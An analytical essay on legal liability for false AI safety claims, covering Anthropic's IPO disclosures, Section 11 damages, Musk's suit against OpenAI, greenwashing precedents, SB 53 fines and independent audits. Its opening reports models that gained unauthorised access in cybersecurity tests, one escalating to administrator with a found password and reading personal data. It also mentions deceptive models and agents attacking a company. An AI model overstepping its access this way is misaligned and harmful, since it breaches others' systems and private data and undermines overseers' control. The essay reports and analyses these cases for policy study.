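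Anthropic was more specific about past incidents. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. If a fifth model had also gained such access, the disclosure would be wrong, and if the error were material, Anthropic would be liable even if it had not known about it. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed an open FTC inquiry.

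Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. A court could treat this as a statement of fact about its investigation or as an opinion about what the models were doing. Either way, a reasonable investor would assume that someone had searched the logs properly. If nobody had, the statement would omit a fact that *Omnicare* requires Anthropic to disclose.

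The first amendment, filed on 2 November, added another unusually specific statement, that Anthropic's internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the threshold concerns AI "dramatically" accelerating progress. The statement is a forecast, but it also implies that Anthropic had estimates supporting it, which the company's files can confirm or contradict. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 18 November, "may imminently" would have been too weak. Anthropic is not liable under Section 11 for leaving the statement out of the October version, because that section lets investors sue only over the text that took effect.

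Other statements leave Anthropic more room. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if tests show a need for more work, but "may" does not oblige it to do so. Anthropic also warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Given these statements, a shareholder could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised always to delay a release when more work was needed.

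### Whether the warnings were strong enough

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz argued that the company mentioned this only briefly and downplayed the danger. Some of its staff have been blunter. City AM quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is more than 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low.

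A reader who sees "could" cannot tell whether Anthropic means one chance in ten or one in a million, so Mowshowitz has a point that the document informs people poorly. But this criticism would be a weak basis for a lawsuit. Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's similar ones were public, so the filing did not conceal them from the market. An employee's estimate is also not necessarily the company's opinion, and *Omnicare* does not require a company to list every view its staff hold.

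### What a fall in the share price could cost

Section 11 damages for an investor who still holds his shares are the price he paid, capped at the offering price, minus the shares' value when he sues. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97. For an investor who paid $97, damages would therefore be calculated from the $83 offering price.

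Suppose Anthropic had written in its registration statement that it tested every model before using it internally, and leaked records later showed it had skipped several. The table gives the result at three possible share prices, assuming that all 1.127 billion shares remain traceable, their holders paid $97 per share, and the revelation caused the entire fall in price.

| Share price at the time of the suit | Loss per share for a buyer at $97 | Section 11 damages per share | Total damages |
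|---|---|---|---|
| $87 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| $73 | $24 | $10 | $11.3 billion |
| $60 | $37 | $23 | $25.9 billion |

At $73, the total equals the maximum SB 53 penalty for 11,270 violations. A real payment would probably be much lower, because most such cases settle for a fraction of the maximum. Some shares would also no longer be traceable, and Anthropic could try to prove that a weak stock market caused part of the fall. But even 2% of $11.3 billion is $226 million, more than Boeing paid the SEC.

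The first row shows how easily the deterrent can disappear. If the shares had risen to $200 before the scandal and then dropped to $100, investors would have lost $100 a share and could recover nothing under Section 11. They would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, with evidence of what the executives knew. Section 11 liability is greatest if the truth comes out while the price is near or below $83.

These damages are also a poor measure of harm to the public, because they depend on what investors lost. If an untested model helped a criminal shut down a hospital, shareholders could recover their losses, but patients would have no claim under Section 11. Anthropic could owe billions if the skipped tests harmed nobody but alarmed the market, and might owe nothing if investors were pleased that it had saved money on testing. Because the company would pay the damages, shareholders who kept their shares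 would bear part of the cost of their own compensation.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for AI. The filing covers investors' risks at length because securities law requires their disclosure. A prospectus for the public would need its own penalty for false statements, or developers would have less reason to write it carefully.

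### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the next year and took large investments from Microsoft. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft as a defendant.

Musk argued that the founders had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and openly for the benefit of humanity. He claimed that this mission was binding because his donations had created a charitable trust, which requires recipients to use the money for the donor's purpose. OpenAI denied making any such binding promise. It replied that Musk had himself discussed a profit-making structure in 2017 and wanted to control it, and that he was suing to hold back a competitor of xAI.

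In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She considered it debatable whether the founders' emails and other writings had created an enforceable trust or contract. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. The evidence by then included private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then switched to a for-profit company a few months later, their statement would turn out to have been a lie.

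Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, which began in Oakland in late April. He kept his claims for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had kept a benefit they should in fairness give up. Without the fraud claims, the trial could decide less about honesty, because a charity can break a trust without having lied when it accepted the money. Musk had sought up to $134 billion, thousands of times his donations, and later asked that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

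In May the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and ruled for the defendants. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim after he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. He said he had trusted Altman's reassurances until late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's plans for a much larger investment. OpenAI pointed to the subsidiary it had announced in 2019. Musk said he would appeal.

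Musk lost because he sued too late, so the jury did not have to decide whether the founders made a binding promise, whether they meant it or whether OpenAI broke it. The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI kept its mission, or that Musk would have won if he had sued in time.

Time limits are a particular problem for promises about a mission, because a company can depart from its mission gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have too little evidence, but may lose the right to sue by waiting for proof. Section 11 is stricter, requiring investors to sue within a year of when they discovered the false statement, or should have, and in any case within three years of the public offering. For Anthropic's offering, the three-year limit expires in about November 2029, even if investors have not yet discovered that a statement about its safety tests was false.

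## How the cases compare, and whether a false AI safety claim pays

Companies accused of misrepresenting themselves have paid between nothing and billions of dollars, and those that made the most specific claims did not pay the most. The years in the table are approximate and run from the first known claim to a settlement, order or judgment. Several companies settled without admitting that they had said anything false.

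| Case | Subject of the claim | Precision | Who or what exposed it | Years to sanction | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike | Suppliers' practice | Mixed | An employee who leaked an audit | 6 | $1.5 million to a factory monitor |
| Volkswagen | Product | Mixed | University engineers | 8 | Over $9.5 billion in redress, plus penalties |
| Kohl's and Walmart | Product | Precise | The FTC | 7 | $5.5 million together |
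| KLM | Product and future conduct | Mostly vague | A campaign group | At least 2 | €18,212 in legal costs |
| Boeing | Product | Mostly vague | Crash investigations | 4 | $200 million |
| DWS | Internal practice | Mixed | A former executive | 5 | $19 million and €25 million |
| Vale | Safety certificates | Precise | A dam collapse | Up to 7 | $55.9 million |
| Delphia | Product | Precise | SEC examiners | 5 | $225,000 |
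| IntelliVision | Product | Precise | A government laboratory's published tests | 6 | Nothing |
| Pieces | Product | Precise | The Texas attorney general | 1 | Nothing |
| Nate | Product | Precise | Journalists | Case pending | Nothing so far |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Internal practice | Disputed wording | A watchdog group | No known action | Nothing |
| OpenAI, California's suit | Internal practice | Mixed | The company its agents attacked | Case pending | Nothing so far |

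In most of these cases, the company already had the information that contradicted its claim. Nike had the audit, Volkswagen's engineers had confirmed the excess emissions, and DWS's staff had counted the research notes that did not mention ESG. KLM had even published the contradictory information on its own website. Pieces is an exception, because Texas never published its evidence.

Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars and IntelliVision's software, but they usually learned that a claim about internal practice was false only after an insider spoke out, a disaster happened or a public authority demanded records.

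How much a company paid depended mainly on which law applied and what it had sold. Volkswagen had to compensate people for whole cars. A precise claim is easier to disprove, but precision alone does not make a false claim expensive. IntelliVision's claim of "zero bias" was very precise, but the FTC had no easy way to collect money for it.

The table cannot reveal how often companies get away with false claims, since it leaves out all those that nobody discovered.

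### When a false claim pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. The same reasoning gives a simple test for a company that is considering a false claim. The claim pays if

G > p × (F + L)

Here G is the company's gain from the claim, and p is the chance that someone catches the company and an authority or court sanctions it. F is the fine, and L is the company's other losses, such as refunds, damages and lost customers. The test assumes that the company cares only about the average result, not risk.

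Becker compares an offense with the offender's other options, so G depends on whether the company could have made its claim truthfully. A company that could not have done so gains all the business that the claim brings in, while one that could have run the promised safety test gains only what it saved by skipping it. If the test would have cost $2 million and caused no delay, G is $2 million, however much revenue the model earns.

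The test also assumes that the company keeps its gain after losing the case. If a court also takes the gain away, the claim pays only if G > p × (G + F + L). A company that expects to go unpunished four times out of five may still profit.

Finally, the test assumes that the company can pay the fine, which a bankrupt startup such as Joonko cannot.

Becker pointed out that catching offenders uses public money, while a fine only transfers money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving p and doubling the fine deters them just as well and costs less. His model therefore favours rare but very large fines for such offenders. SB 53 has no routine inspections to raise p, and its fine is not large enough to make up for their absence.

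### A month's revenue against the fine

SB 53's main duties apply once a developer's annual revenue passes $500 million, or about $42 million a month. Suppose a developer of about that size falsely states that it has completed its safety tests, releases a model a month early, and earns an extra month's revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If p is 0.2 and the company loses nothing else, each violation costs it $200,000 on average. The average fines would cancel the month's gain only if the developer committed about 208 separate violations.

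Nobody has measured p, so its value is assumed. The table varies p, the number of violations and the other losses, and compares SB 53's fine with a fine of 3% of annual turnover.

| Scenario | p | Fine (F) | Other losses (L) | Expected cost | Gain left from $41.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | 0.2 | $1m | 0 | $0.2m | $41.5m |
| One violation, certain to be punished | 1 | $1m | 0 | $1m | $40.7m |
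| Ten violations | 0.2 | $10m | 0 | $2m | $39.7m |
| 208 violations | 0.2 | $208m | 0 | $41.6m | $0.1m |
| One violation and lost business | 0.2 | $1m | $100m | $20.2m | $21.5m |
| The same, more likely to be punished | 0.5 | $1m | $100m | $50.5m | Loss of $8.8m |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | 0.2 | $15m | 0 | $3m | $38.7m |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, certain | 1 | $15m | 0 | $15m | $26.7m |

Better detection achieves little while the fine stays at $1 million. Even if California caught every false claim, the company would keep almost all of its gain from a single violation. Losses other than the fine matter much more. They would have to reach about $207 million to cancel the gain at p = 0.2, and about $82 million at p = 0.5.

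The EU's fine of 3% of turnover is also smaller than a month's revenue, which is more than 8% of a year's. At p = 0.2, its expected cost is about two days' revenue. Unlike SB 53's fine, the EU fine grows with the company's revenue. At the same p, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would have to commit more than 8,300 violations before its expected fines under SB 53 equaled a month's revenue. This compares only the size of the fines, since the EU fine does not cover false claims made to the public.

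A month's revenue probably overstates the gain, because serving customers costs money. If the developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, the gain falls to about $17 million and the break-even point to 83 violations. Delay favours the company, because sanctions in the earlier cases typically took about five years, and at 10% interest a fine due in five years is equivalent to paying 62% of it today. Accounting for delay alone raises the original break-even point from 208 violations to about 335.

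SB 53's fine can still deter a company from faking a cheap precaution. At p = 0.2, the expected fine for one violation exceeds any saving below $200,000. The fine might persuade a developer to pay for a week of outside testing, but not to delay a profitable model.

Securities law can impose much larger costs. In the earlier example of a false statement in Anthropic's registration statement, Section 11 damages came to $11.3 billion if the shares fell to $73. At p = 0.2, the expected cost is about $2.3 billion, enough to offset a month's revenue even for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. A settlement for 2% of the damages, about $226 million, would offset far less than a month's revenue for that company.

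### Penalties that honest companies can bear

A large penalty makes a claim more believable only if honest companies can still afford to make it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows why with an example about education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. In this example, education does not make anyone more productive, but getting an amount y of it takes y units of effort for the less productive workers and y/2 for the others.

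The employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get that much education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and then the employer can identify each group by its education. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

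For a safety claim, the cost is the risk of punishment. A dishonest company faces a chance p of a sanction. An honest company faces a smaller chance, q, because a court may make a mistake or an employee may have misreported a test. The claim separates the two kinds of company if

q × (F + L) < G < p × (F + L)

With a gain of $41.7 million, p at 0.2 and q at 0.02, the total penalty must be between about $208 million and $2.1 billion. A smaller penalty would not deter dishonest companies from making the claim, and a larger one would deter honest companies as well. If q rises to 0.1, the upper limit falls to about $417 million, and if q equals p, no penalty can deter dishonest companies without also deterring honest ones. Honest companies also have to pay for the tests, which narrows the range further.

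In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 hurts the more productive workers, and the employer learns nothing new. Likewise, once a penalty is large enough to deter dishonest companies, increasing it only adds to the risk for honest ones. Regulators do not know p, though, so they have some reason to set the penalty above that minimum.

The legal rules in the earlier cases affect q as well as p. Section 5 and the UCL's deception rules do not require intent, which makes dishonest companies easier to punish but also exposes companies that made honest mistakes to liability. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith lowers q, so it can make safety claims more informative. Lawmakers could have kept this exception and still set a much higher maximum fine.

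### Evidence on gains, detection and losses

Research on environmental claims suggests which companies have most to gain from false ones. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Large AI developers are growing very fast, and many want favourable decisions from regulators. The finding doesn't measure how much money a false claim brings in.

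The chance of punishment, p, combines the chance of exposure with the chance that a sanction follows. It appears to be low for environmental claims. *Greenwash*, by the economists Lyon and Maxwell (2011), cites a 2009 survey in which TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, faulted 98% of 2,219 products with green claims. TerraChoice counted vagueness and irrelevance as faults, so many of these claims may have been lawful. But even if only one in ten was unlawful, regulators could hardly have pursued more than a few of the unlawful ones.

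AI developers can be caught breaking their promises quickly and still face no penalty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two examples tracked by the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI. In one, xAI wrote in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

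In the other example, Google had promised new safety evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, then said it had run additional ones. Gallagher mentions no official action in either case. The Midas Project has an interest in portraying these as violations, but the xAI example needs little interpretation because both numbers were public.

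Other losses, L, could deter false claims more than fines do, but there is little evidence on them. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists reputational damage and lost trust among the consequences of AI washing but measures neither. Share prices in the earlier cases don't clearly show the effect of a false claim. Nike's shares barely moved on the day it settled, but investors had known about the allegations for years, and Vale's much larger loss followed a dam collapse. The survey about an imaginary health insurer suggests that customers may not punish a false claim to use AI.

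Critics may punish hypocrisy more than poor performance. Lyon and Maxwell note that activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave BP a mock award for greenwashing, while Exxon, a vocal climate change sceptic, attracted less attention. An AI developer that presents itself as more careful than its rivals may therefore lose more when someone exposes a false claim, though it may also gain more while people believe the claim.

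### Silence as a way to avoid penalties

A company that fears punishment for a misleading claim can tell the whole truth or say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell modeled this choice for a company with two projects, each of which succeeds with a probability r that everyone knows. The manager learns the result of each project with probability θ. He can publish or withhold what he learns but cannot lie, so he can mislead only by announcing a success and hiding a failure. An activist may discover this and punish the company.

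Hiding a failure works because outsiders can't tell whether the manager is hiding a bad result or never learned the result. With no penalty, a manager who knows of one success and one failure always publishes only the success. As the expected penalty rises, he does this less often, and he stops once it exceeds the difference in value between a success and a failure.

The company then either publishes both its success and its failure or publishes neither. A company with a good reputation gains little from announcing a success, since people expected one, and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it stays silent. A company with a poor reputation has more to gain from the success and less to lose from the failure, so it publishes both.

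When penalties are high, companies stay silent if their chance of success, r, is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the share of their results that managers learn. This threshold is 67% if managers learn half of their results and 91% if they learn 90% of them. It rises because outsiders assume that a silent manager has something to hide. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may have good reason to encourage companies to measure their environmental effects.

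The same reasoning suggests that penalties for misleading AI safety claims work better when developers have to run tests. If people know that a developer has tested its model for a particular danger, they will notice if it doesn't publish the result. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests.

Some evidence supports the model's prediction that companies with poor reputations disclose more under pressure. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave the environment in their annual reports, according to research that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Another study found that shareholder resolutions made companies in polluting industries more likely than others to answer a survey about their carbon emissions. Companies that disclose more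 do not necessarily disclose more honestly, though.

The evidence on silence is more anecdotal. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which managers avoided publicising their good works for fear of looking self-serving. Nike's decision to withhold its responsibility report is another example of such silence.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

Companies can also replace promises that outsiders can check with vague ones. Developers' safety frameworks already contained many vague promises before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

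All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company may have better safeguards than it describes. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. But a framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. Firmer promises were possible, because at least one competitor had already made them.

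Some companies weakened their safety frameworks before anyone could enforce them under SB 53. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the pace of AI research with one that mentioned only "substantially accelerating" it. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. Both companies may have been preparing for new laws.

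Two later changes fit the objection better. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding precautions attached to them. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy, but as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic 2026).

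OpenAI made a similar change on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and aims to meet "baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework, on which the complaint relied, still covers practices that OpenAI (2026) says "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI also needed a public summary for the EU's code of practice, so the complaint may not have prompted the change. California would now find it harder to use the monitoring promised in the Preparedness Framework as the basis for an SB 53 claim about the July 2026 attack.

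Anthropic's best-known retreat is weaker evidence for the objection. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic also said that the old policy had discouraged it from admitting that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger costly precautions. Anthropic had already named a different document as its binding framework, so fear of SB 53's fines probably had little to do with the change.

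People disagreed about how firm the old commitment had been. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. But in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. A promise can therefore sound firmer in conversation than in the text a court would read.

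The revisions suggest that SB 53 has encouraged companies to separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. Companies still make those promises, but they can't safely lie in them. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk in any document, so a developer that invents a test result in a voluntary report breaks the law. The developer can, however, abandon a voluntary plan without breaching SB 53's duty to follow its own framework.

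Anthropic's new policy also added a possible source of liability by promising a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger and the company's reasons for continuing. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the policy but came to see these reports as a real gain in transparency, although the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. A report on what a company has done is easier to prove false than a promise about what it will do, so replacing promises with reports does not necessarily make a company harder to hold liable.

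Supporters of the law can add that it makes retreats visible, because a developer must publicly justify any material change to its statutory framework. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that under the law such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The requirement has less effect when the framework contains few commitments. A minimum standard for the framework's contents would address the vagueness more directly than a lower fine would.

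Precise promises were also unreliable without liability. xAI's 50% limit on lying was the kind of promise that critics of liability want to preserve, but the company released a model above the limit within a week.

### What independent audits would change

An independent audit could raise the chance of catching a dishonest company and lower the chance of punishing an honest one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts check developers' safety and security claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to the models. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

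The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception. A company determined to lie might therefore pass the audits that are possible now.

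Even with better detection, SB 53's fine would not be a deterrent by itself. If audits raised p to 0.9, the total penalty would still have to be about $46 million to offset the month's gain for the developer in the earlier example. Audits could have more effect through customers and insurers. If governments bought only audited systems, as the proposal recommends for public procurement, a company that failed its audit would lose business without any lawsuit. Honest companies could also show their audit results to sceptical buyers.

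The main danger is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them, as TÜV SÜD allegedly did when it certified Vale's dam. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. They also want new ways of paying auditors and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

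An audit is also only as strict as the rules it checks against. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework is easy to satisfy. Rather than let companies write their own standards, she prefers the accounting model, in which an independent board writes them under SEC oversight. She also reports the view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best methods. An expert board could partly address his concern because it could revise its standards more quickly than a legislature.

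Stricter rules have had little political success in American states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of legislation up to June 2026, found that modest bills following existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, with penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty would have been $30 million, or less than a month's revenue for a developer at SB 53's threshold.
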